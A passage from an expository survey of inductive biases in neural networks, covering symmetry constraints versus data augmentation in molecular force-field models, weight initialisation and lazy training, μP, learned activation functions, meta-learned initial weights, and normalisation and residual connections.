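The alternative to a special architecture is to train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data, or to add a penalty to the loss. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested a penalty of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(f(R_m x),\, R_m y\big)$$

where $x$ is a molecule, $y$ is the correct answer and each $R_m$ is a random rotation. This version compares the outputs with rotated correct answers, so it works much like training on rotated copies. Residual pathway priors offer a softer constraint within the architecture.

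Bigi and colleagues estimated how many copies a network would need to learn each symmetry from data. They assumed that energies change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), and that the farthest relevant neighbour is 4 Å away. That neighbour can be anywhere on a sphere with an area of 201 Å², which gives about 20,000 distinguishable positions. Learning that the order of 30 neighbours does not matter would take $30!$ copies, or about $3\times10^{32}$, and nearly all networks build that symmetry in.

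The figure for rotation is too low under its own assumptions because it leaves out rotations of the other atoms about the line to the farthest atom. Including these could multiply the count by 250. However, a network that generalises between orientations does not need to be trained on all of them.

### Scaling with built-in geometry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network, each for one pass through 34 million structures from the neutral part of Open Molecules 2025, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. All four use message passing, in which every atom repeatedly receives numbers computed from its neighbours within a cutoff distance. The unconstrained network uses the raw relative positions of neighbours, and the other three are built to respect rotational symmetry in different ways.

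| Network | Geometric information | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Compute exponent | Fall in error with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 1.9-fold |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 2.2-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 3.2-fold |
| eSEN | Quantities up to order 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 6.4-fold |

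The error here is a loss that combines energy and forces. If it falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ with compute $C$, 100 times the compute divides it by $100^{\gamma}$, which gives the last column. Halving the error takes about 130 times the compute for the unconstrained network and 5.6 times for eSEN. The ranking was similar when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical graphics cards instead of arithmetic operations.

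The compute exponents are consistent with the other two columns. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and examples, with exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as in the previous section, the error falls with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.15 for the unconstrained network and 0.39 for eSEN. For all four networks, it is best to increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportions.

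A change in the exponent is striking because the gap between the networks then widens as compute grows. It is less clear that symmetry causes the change. GemNet-OC carries only order-0 quantities but scales better than EGNN, which carries vectors. GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms instead of two, and its cutoff is 10 Å instead of 6 Å. The networks also differ in depth, and the largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters, compared with 79 million for the largest unconstrained network.

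A cleaner comparison varies the highest order within eSEN. Raising it from 2 to 4 improved the compute exponent. Both versions respect rotational symmetry exactly, so the gain must come from richer information about direction or from the extra computation it requires. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, makes the same point about an earlier network, NequIP. Its error fell faster with more data at order 1 or higher than at order 0, even though the order-0 version was already rotation-invariant. On water and ice, NequIP trained on 133 configurations predicted forces at least as accurately as an earlier model trained on 133,500.

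The symmetry penalty did not reproduce the gain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with the penalty, using five rotations per structure and giving the penalty the same weight as the main loss. The data exponent rose slightly, the parameter exponent fell, and the compute exponent stayed the same. Because the network processed six versions of every structure, the error at a given compute budget was about 29% higher. They tried only this kind of penalty. Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations helped a little, also without changing the exponent.

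Rotated copies helped more when data were scarce. With 100 passes through 1% of the structures, the unconstrained network overfitted unless it was trained on rotated copies. Adding the copies restored its exponent to about 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

### Rotated copies with enough training

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared two networks with more similar architectures: a standard transformer and one that respects rotations, reflections and shifts. The networks predicted the motion of colliding rigid objects from their positions at two moments, using a dataset of 400,000 simulated scenes. This task has the same symmetry as molecular modeling, as long as the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

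The equivariant transformer needed less data than the standard one, but the standard one matched it when trained for thousands of passes on transformed copies of the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error at every compute budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. There was no sign that this advantage grows with compute. The compute exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the standard one, a difference within the uncertainty.

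At an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. That overstates the practical reduction in compute, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Training times could differ by a factor of ten for the same operation count. Both transformers also had other human knowledge built in. Half of the attention heads operated only within one object, and the output stage forced each object to move rigidly, which improved accuracy substantially in early tests.

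AlphaFold 3, a version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, relaxed the strict equivariance of earlier versions, including AlphaFold 2 (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*). Brehmer and colleagues describe it as one of two prominent projects whose developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without strict equivariance, but comparing it with earlier versions does not isolate how much the constraint contributed.

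### A transformer without a molecular graph

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed the list of neighbours as well as the rotational constraint. They used the attention layers of the language model Llama 2 unchanged and gave them atomic coordinates, so every atom could attend to every other atom at any distance.

The trained network's average attention between two atoms a distance $r$ apart fell roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers and $1/r$ in later layers. Attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å, the range engineers usually choose as a cutoff. In later layers, isolated atoms also attended over longer distances than atoms in crowded regions, which a fixed cutoff does not allow.

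Kreiman and colleagues compare these curves with electrostatic forces and energies. The resemblance is only suggestive, because an attention weight measures how much information passes from one atom to another, and some individual heads attended more to distant atoms. Their test on artificial data gives better evidence. They assigned molecules pairwise energies that fell with the distance $r$ between atoms as $1/r$, $1/r^2$ or $1/r^4$, and trained a separate transformer on each rule. The exponent of the learned attention was close to the true exponent across the three rules, and the match improved with more data and larger networks.

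They then compared a transformer with a small eSEN network, training both on the same 4 million structures from Open Molecules 2025 with about the same compute.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer was 9% more accurate on energies and 41% less accurate on forces. It also ran faster, because current chips and software suit its operations. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the average cosine similarity between the predicted forces and the correctly rotated ones was above 0.99. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the model's rotational symmetry is close but not exact.

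They also gave the transformer position embeddings that imposed an arbitrary order on the atoms. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, a small fraction of the model's error. Bigi and colleagues' count implies that the model could not learn to disregard the order, but the count treats every ordering as a separate case, whereas a transformer only has to learn to ignore the embeddings.

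### Why the two studies disagree

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover, while Kreiman and colleagues think that many physical biases can come from data. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, partly because their unconstrained networks are very different. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a message-passing network that exchanged information only between pairs of nearby atoms. It had only five layers because adding more made it worse. Its low exponent may reflect these limits as well as the missing symmetry.

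Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fed the coordinates straight into a plain transformer, but its error soon stopped falling. Kreiman and colleagues succeeded with a much more elaborate training procedure. They first trained the transformer to predict positions, forces and energies as a sequence of discrete symbols, as a language model predicts words, and then trained it on the continuous values. Both stages used rotated copies. The second stage needed large batches and a carefully chosen limit on the size of the gradients, and whenever training became unstable, they restarted it at half the learning rate. In a smaller test, supplying exact coordinates alongside the discrete symbols cut the force error from about 60 to 40 meV/Å.

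The phrase "without physical priors" is therefore accurate for the attention layers but not the whole system. The rotated copies encode the same fact about physics as an equivariant architecture. Kreiman and colleagues removed much of the human design from the network and added some to the training procedure.

The two studies also measured different things at different scales. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted slopes, whereas Kreiman and colleagues compared two networks at a single compute budget, which is not enough to estimate a slope. That budget, $8.5\times10^{19}$ operations, is about 200 times what the largest unconstrained message-passing network would use in one pass through Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's data. If their fitted curves held that far, eSEN's error would be about 1/25 of the unconstrained network's. The transformer did not trail eSEN by nearly that much. Either the transformer scales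 much better than the unconstrained message-passing network, or eSEN's steep improvement does not continue. The comparison is rough, because repeated training on only 4 million structures may have held eSEN back.

### Evidence from 2026

Bigi and colleagues tested an unconstrained network, PET (Point-Edge Transformer). PET keeps the list of neighbours, and its design makes predictions independent of the atoms' overall position and the order in which they are listed. It learns rotational symmetry from rotated copies of the training examples. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 on a standard measure of how well a model identifies stable materials, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, and was more accurate than eSEN on a test of heat conduction.

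On SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and peptides, the small eSEN had lower force errors than the small PET on six of the seven subsets. The large PET had lower force errors than the large eSEN on five subsets and lower energy errors on all seven. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale, although Bigi and colleagues did not match the two families' sizes or fit scaling exponents. PET trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues infer from running speeds that the two used similar compute.

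Equivariant networks have improved too. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of NequIP and a related network, Allegro, on extremely large datasets. They report leading speeds and excellent accuracy on a range of benchmarks. The speed advantage of unconstrained networks may therefore depend partly on how much work engineers have put into the software for each kind of network.

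Abbott and colleagues found that the constraint causes more problems as the target gets harder. Some properties, such as descriptions of electron density, need quantities of order 6 or more, but engineers usually stop at order 4 to save time and memory. On slightly disordered gold crystals, an equivariant network could not fit some high-order targets at all. It fitted others by combining lower orders, but often generalised no better than a prediction of zero. It both fitted and generalised well only for the orders it represented directly. These failures came from the limit on order, a hard bias that exact symmetry had encouraged because high orders take so much computation. PET has no such limit, and larger versions were both more accurate and closer to exact symmetry.

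The remaining violations are easy to detect. In an equivariance test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored near zero. Domina and colleagues found that the median ratio of PET's symmetry violation to its overall error was 10% for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces, so most of the error had other causes.

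A small violation of rotational symmetry can still change a calculation's result. One crystal form of titanium is unstable at low temperature but so symmetrical that the forces on its atoms cancel exactly. When searching for a stable arrangement, an equivariant network leaves the atoms in place, whereas PET's slight asymmetry pushes them towards a different crystal form. That may help in a search for stable materials, but it would mislead someone studying the original form. Bigi and colleagues recommend restoring the symmetry when it matters, by averaging predictions over rotations or removing the forces that would break it. In long simulations, they suggest turning the molecule to a new random orientation at every step so that the errors do not build up in one direction.

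## Initial weights and activation functions

Engineers usually start training from random weights and have to decide how large to make them. They also choose the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Both choices affect whether a deep network trains at all, and can affect which of many equally good fits to the training data it reaches.

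### Keeping the signal at a steady size

Take a network with $n$ ReLU units in every layer, offsets of zero, and independent random weights with mean zero and variance $c/n$. Each unit adds up $n$ products of a weight and an input, so the mean square of the sum $y$ is

$$E[y^2] = n\cdot\frac{c}{n}\cdot E[x^2] = c\,E[x^2]$$

Positive and negative sums are equally likely, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared signal by $c/2$.

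| $c$ | Factor per layer | Factor after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $9\times10^{-16}$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | $6\times10^{8}$ |

The derivatives that backpropagation passes down from the output follow nearly the same rule. In a 50-layer network, the lowest layers get almost no gradient with $c=1$ and an enormous one with $c=3$.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) calculated the variance that initial weights should have with activation functions such as tanh, which, unlike ReLU, leave small inputs almost unchanged. Keeping the signal steady in the forward pass requires a variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$, and keeping the gradient steady in the backward pass requires $1/n_{\text{out}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. They compromised on $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$,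 which equals $1/n$ when all layers have width $n$. The usual rule at the time gave $1/(3n)$.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, accounted for the halving by ReLU and arrived at $c=2$. Their formula explains why an earlier team had trouble with a network whose weights all started with a standard deviation of 0.01. As the gradient passed back from the tenth convolutional layer to the second, it shrank to about 1/17,000 of the size it would have had under the new rule.

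With $c=1$, the typical size of a ReLU signal falls by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network learned with either $c=1$ or $c=2$, although it started later with $c=1$, while a 30-layer network learned only with $c=2$. On a 14-layer network that trained with both values, the top-5 error on ImageNet was 13.44% with $c=1$ (Glorot and Bengio's rule) and 13.34% with $c=2$. In these experiments, the initial scale determined whether a very deep network could learn, but made almost no difference to how well a shallower one generalised.

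### Lazy training and feature learning

In other settings the initial scale does select the solution. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved this for a model simple enough to solve exactly:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$$

All the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so every coefficient $\beta_i$ starts at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit it. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches

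$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s\,x_i)$$

where $s$ takes whatever value makes the prediction equal 5. Starting from $\alpha=10$ gives coefficients of 1.00 and 2.00, $\alpha=1$ gives 0.92 and 2.04, and $\alpha=0.01$ gives 0.02 and 2.49. A large $\alpha$ thus leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, and a tiny one approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is 0 and 2.5.

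The difference arises because the gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$. Large weights change little relative to their size, so the two coefficients grow steadily in proportion to their inputs. Small weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the input, so the coefficient with the larger input gets far ahead before the other has grown much.

If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, training from a small initialization needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples, while training from a large one needs on the order of $d$. However, Woodworth and colleagues also show that the initialization scale $\alpha$ may have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse solution.

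Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for the case where weights hardly move. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + (w-w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ is a list of numbers computed from the input by rules that training does not change. A lazily trained network is therefore a linear model on fixed features, much like the image-recognition systems used before 2012, except that its features come from the architecture and the random initial weights.

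Chizat and colleagues forced two wide convolutional networks into this lazy regime by multiplying their outputs by ten million, so that tiny changes in the weights were enough to change the predictions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet and from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11. Linear methods with other fixed features, including one with hand-designed features, had reached 82% to 84%. The gap overstates how much the lazy regime lowers accuracy, because the lazy networks had not fitted their training images; their training accuracy was 55% and 61%. In other work, a specially designed convolutional network in the same regime had reached 77.4%. That is still well short of what ordinary training achieves, so feature learning accounts for a good part of the accuracy of these networks.

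### Wide networks and μP

The usual rules for initial weights push a network towards lazy training as it gets wider. Suppose the output is $\sum_i a_i h_i$ over $n$ hidden units, with random $a_i$ of size about $1/\sqrt n$. At the start the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. During training, gradient descent moves each $h_i$ in whichever direction helps given the sign of $a_i$, so the changes add up. If every $h_i$ moves by $\Delta$, the output moves by about

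$$n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\Delta = \sqrt n\,\Delta$$

In a two-layer network whose output is scaled by $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of hidden units, the hidden units have to change by 0.1 to change the output by 1 when $n$ is 100, but only by 0.01 when $n$ is 10,000. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, networks with this scaling generalised worse as they got wider, while networks scaled by $1/n$ kept a low error.

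The maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in *Tensor Programs IV* (2021), extends this correction to deep networks. In a network of width $n$, its output weights start at a size of about $1/n$ or less, so the hidden units have to move by about 1 whatever the width. It also sets a separate learning rate for each kind of layer. Each unit in a middle layer adds up $n$ changes that point the same way. The optimiser Adam moves all weights by similar amounts, so with Adam the learning rate for those layers has to fall in proportion to $1/n$. The method is called "maximal update" because it aims to let every layer change as much as it can without making the output grow with the width.

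One practical benefit of μP is that the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider. In *Tensor Programs V* (2021), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. μP is a strong human choice because it makes the network learn features, but it doesn't specify which ones, so an engineer can use the same rule for images, text or molecules.

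### Simple functions from random weights

In the small network with 54 weight settings described earlier, more than half of the settings computed the function that always outputs 0. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter–function map is biased towards simple functions*, by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), reports a similar imbalance in much larger ReLU networks. These networks took seven binary inputs, which gives 128 possible input combinations and $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The researchers drew weights at random many times, wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 outputs, and measured its complexity by how well the string compressed. Frequency fell steeply as complexity increased. If every function were equally likely, a highly compressible string would almost never appear.

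This preference depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network without offsets, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the output and leaves the predicted category unchanged, so large weights do not make the function more complicated. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so with large weights it acts almost like a step, and a small change in the input can flip the output.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* used this property to vary the prior. Tanh networks with large initial weights were much less biased towards simple functions, and after training they generalised worse when the true function was simple. This is good evidence that the prior affects the trained network, at least for small Boolean problems.

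### Activation functions for different tasks

Kaiming He and colleagues let training adjust the activation function. Their version passes positive inputs through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned number $a$, so $a=0$ gives ReLU and $a=1$ gives a straight line. With one $a$ per layer, this added 13 parameters to a 14-layer network and reduced its top-1 error on ImageNet from 33.8% to 32.7%. The first layer ended up with $a=0.68$, while $a$ was below 0.25 in all but one of the later layers. He and colleagues exempted these parameters from weight decay because it pulls $a$ towards zero, which would have favoured plain ReLU.

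Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched a much larger set of activation functions. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would also work in later training runs.

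For classifying small images, the search found little to improve. Starting from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Starting from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that were about as accurate as ReLU. Researchers seem to have reached a good choice for this kind of task by trial and error, though Teney and colleagues tested this only in small fully connected networks.

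When the same networks instead had to output the category as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned activation functions clearly beat ReLU. The trained networks also computed more complex functions, meaning that their outputs went up and down more along straight lines between training examples. The task partly guarantees this result, because the numbering of categories such as "cat" and "truck" is arbitrary and a network's output has to jump abruptly between images that may look alike.

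A more natural test used 16 tables of real measurements. Ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse on them than decision trees, which divide the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees, and learning a separate function for each input column sometimes made them better. On some of the tables, simple functions worked best and ReLU did nearly as well. How much simplicity helps therefore varies even among tables, and an engineer who uses ReLU everywhere has made a choice that suits images better than some other data.

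On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so complexity does not fully explain how the activation function affects accuracy.

### Initial weights learned from other tasks

Random initial weights can express only general preferences. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* describes experiments with weights that already suit a family of tasks. The researchers used meta-learning, which practises on many related tasks to improve how a network learns a new one. For each task, the network takes one step from its initial weights $\theta$:

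$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\odot\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The program then measures the error of $\theta'$ on further examples of the same task and adjusts both $\theta$ and the step sizes $\alpha$ to reduce this error. Every weight has its own step size, so the method learns part of the optimiser as well as the starting point.

The researchers trained 430 models of four kinds: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a built-in memory). In one task, the models had to learn a logical rule about 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. They received each object as either a picture or a string of four bits. With ten examples and random initial weights, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 85.9% across architectures and input formats. With learned initial weights, it ranged from 93.5% to 94.7%, so the spread fell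 from 8.4 points to 1.2.

Another task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. The table shows percentage accuracy after 200 steps from random weights and after one step from learned weights.

| Architecture | Random start | Learned start, all alphabets | Learned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
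| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

The gap between the transformer and the convolutional network shrank from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM's gap grew slightly, from 65 to 69. When the practice tasks used only alphabets from before 500 AD and the test alphabets stayed the same, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34 (last column). Built-in locality and weight sharing helped most when practice had not prepared the network for the test.

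The method failed on one version of an arithmetic task. The models were given noisy values of the remainder after division by some number $m$ and had to predict the remainder for other inputs. After training on odd values of $m$ up to 39, they did fairly well on even ones, with mean squared errors mostly between 0.8 and 2.5. After training on values from 1 to 20, they had errors above 50 on values from 21 to 40. In all 21 combinations of architecture, input format and number of examples, these errors were larger than those of models trained for ten ordinary steps from random weights. An LSTM that the researchers examined kept fitting curves that resembled the ones from its earlier training, even though the examples clearly fit a different curve.

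The researchers conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the initial weights. Their results support this when new tasks resemble the practice tasks, and they weaken the case for treating architecture as the main source of bias. When an experiment trains different architectures from random weights, the results depend on both the architecture and the starting weights, so a poor result does not show that the architecture is unsuited to the task. But the learned weights also had advantages over the random ones. They came with tuned step sizes, while all the random starts used the same learning rate, and they were learned through practice on at least 40,000 sampled tasks. The models were also small, with few layers and usually no more than 64 units per layer.

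Human choices shape the weights here too. For the logical rules, the researchers generated the practice tasks from a grammar that makes some rules more common than others. Meta-learning transferred a preference for the more common rules into the weights, so people supplied it through the data rather than the design of the connections.

### How much of the initial scale survives training

Whether ordinary training preserves the effect of its starting point is a separate question. In May 2026, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured this for one property, the scale $\sigma$ of the random weights. They define initialisation memory as

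$$\text{Mem} = \max_{\sigma}\,\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma}\,\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma)$$

where $\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma)$ is the test accuracy averaged over random seeds. A memory of zero means that the initial scale makes no difference to accuracy.

The main experiment used 6,250 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes (the number of examples used for each step) and ten seeds. The table gives the memory in percentage points for some of these runs and for follow-up runs, which used five scales and in some cases only one seed.

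| Training procedure | Batch of 16 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With the lowest learning rate and batches of 128, gradient descent fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale of initial weights, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 epochs to 5,000 left this gap almost unchanged, although Das and colleagues ran that test with a single seed. Small steps keep gradient descent near a path that preserves traces of its starting point. Larger steps, smaller batches and penalties on the weights all reduced the influence of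 the initial weights.

A standard, well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmented data reached 94.2% accuracy with batches of 128. Accuracy differed by 0.0 points between the smallest and largest scales of initial weights, though the researchers did not test the scales in between. They infer that designing initial weights to improve the final predictions has little value under such a recipe, and that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training.

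The experiment supports the advice about scale better than the claim about simplicity. All the networks in the main comparison had the same architecture and activation function, so any preference from these would be present at every scale and would not show up as memory. The networks also rescale their signals during training, which largely cancels the effect of the weights' size. Changing $\sigma$ therefore probably altered the size of each update relative to the weights more than it altered the initial function. The poor results with large weights look more like lazy training than like a prior over functions that survived training.

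### Pretrained weights as a starting point

Pretraining gives a network initial weights that contain far more information than a choice of scale does. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio called unsupervised pretraining, which needs no labels, "a particular form of initialization". They noted that sigmoid networks, whose units output values between 0 and 1, often got stuck early in training when they started from random weights, but not when they started from pretrained ones. Earlier experiments had found that the benefit of pretraining persisted as the number of training examples grew.

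Initial weights can have a lasting effect when they come from pretraining. The same Vision Transformer architecture did much better on ImageNet after pretraining on a larger collection of photographs. Training can therefore erase the scale of the initial weights and still keep much of what the model learned in pretraining.

When a pretrained network is fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, its initial weights can be considered an inductive bias, because they favour some solutions and do not come from those examples, but they are a result of data if both stages are counted as one long training run. The same is true of meta-learned weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* cites an earlier study in which a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, whereas the same architecture needed about 20,000 from a random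 start. The 100 examples do not include the practice tasks used in meta-learning, so they show how much data a prepared network needs to learn one more rule, not how much the whole process used.

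## Normalisation and residual connections

The initial weights control the size of a network's signals only at the start of training. Most deep networks therefore also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals at every step. Nearly all of these layers compute

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of some group of numbers, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The methods differ mainly in how they group the numbers.

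### What each method averages over

Let $x_{ijk}$ be the signal for example $i$, position $j$ and channel $k$, with $B$ examples in a batch, $T$ positions and $C$ channels. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the oldest of the three methods in the table. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the second, and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) simplified layer normalisation to give the third.

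| Method | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i,j}x_{ijk}$ | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ijk}-\mu_k)^2$ | Each channel's average and spread over the batch |
| Layer normalisation | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_k x_{ijk}$ | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_k(x_{ijk}-\mu_{ij})^2$ | Each token's average and spread over its channels |
| RMS normalisation | 0 | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_k x_{ijk}^2$ | Each token's overall size |

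For a token with the four numbers 1, 7, 7 and 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so layer normalisation gives −1, 1, 1 and −1 before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The root mean square is 5, so RMS normalisation gives 0.2, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2. Doubling all four numbers changes neither result. Adding 10 to each changes only the RMS result, which becomes about 0.77, 1.19, 1.19 and 0.77.

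Batch normalisation preserves differences in size between examples. Ioffe and Szegedy rejected using statistics from a single example because this discards the absolute scale of the signals. They also included $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the layer could undo its own normalisation if that helped. Layer normalisation cannot undo its own normalisation, because it uses the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for every token and so cannot restore each token's own scale. This is a hard bias, since the layer that receives the output has to treat two tokens alike if they differ only in size.

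Batch normalisation makes the output for one image during training depend on the other images in the batch, so engineers have to substitute fixed averages when they use the network. Layer normalisation does the same computation in training and in use. Zhang and Sennrich found that leaving the mean out of layer normalisation made little difference to accuracy and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Most open-weight language models released since 2023 use their version, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), while standard vision transformers still use layer normalisation.

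### Weight size and the effective learning rate

Suppose a normalisation layer directly follows a layer with weights $W$. Multiplying $W$ by a positive constant $a$ multiplies the signals, their mean and their standard deviation by $a$, and the constant cancels. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the loss satisfies $L(aW)=L(W)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $W$ gives

$$\nabla L(aW)=\frac{1}{a}\,\nabla L(W)$$

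When a layer's output is normalised, only the direction of its weights affects the function, and larger weights get smaller gradients. If a weight vector $W$ of length 1 has a gradient of length 0.5 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, one step turns the vector by about 2.9 degrees. A vector of length 2 in the same direction has a gradient of length 0.25, and one step turns it by about 0.7 degrees. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta/\lVert W\rVert^2$.

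In a normalised network, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights because rescaling them does not change the loss. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step of plain gradient descent therefore makes the weights longer, so the effective learning rate falls during training unless something such as weight decay shrinks the weights again. The learning rate an engineer chooses sets only the initial effective rate.

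The initial scale of the weights can therefore matter a lot. Das and colleagues tried initial weights that differed in scale by up to a factor of 25. In a normalised layer, the largest weights give an initial effective learning rate 625 times lower than the smallest do.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = x + f(x)$$

A residual block outputs $y = x + f(x)$, where $f$ is computed by the block's layers, known as the residual branch. If the branch's weights are all zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, whereas an ordinary layer with zero weights would lose the input. The design therefore favours functions that change the input a little at each step, though this bias is soft because a branch can still learn to cancel $x$ and replace it. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $1+f'(x)$, so gradients can also reach the lower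 layers without passing through every branch.

The strength of this preference depends on how large $f(x)$ is relative to $x$. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated this for random initial weights. Without normalisation, each branch's output has the same variance as its input, so the two contribute equally to the block's output. The variance therefore doubles with every block and reaches about $10^{15}$ after 50 blocks. With batch normalisation inside the branch, each branch adds a variance of about 1. The input to block $\ell$ has a variance of about $\ell$, so the branch supplies about $1/(\ell+1)$ of the output variance, which is 1% in block 99. Most blocks of a deep normalised network thus start out close to the identity function.

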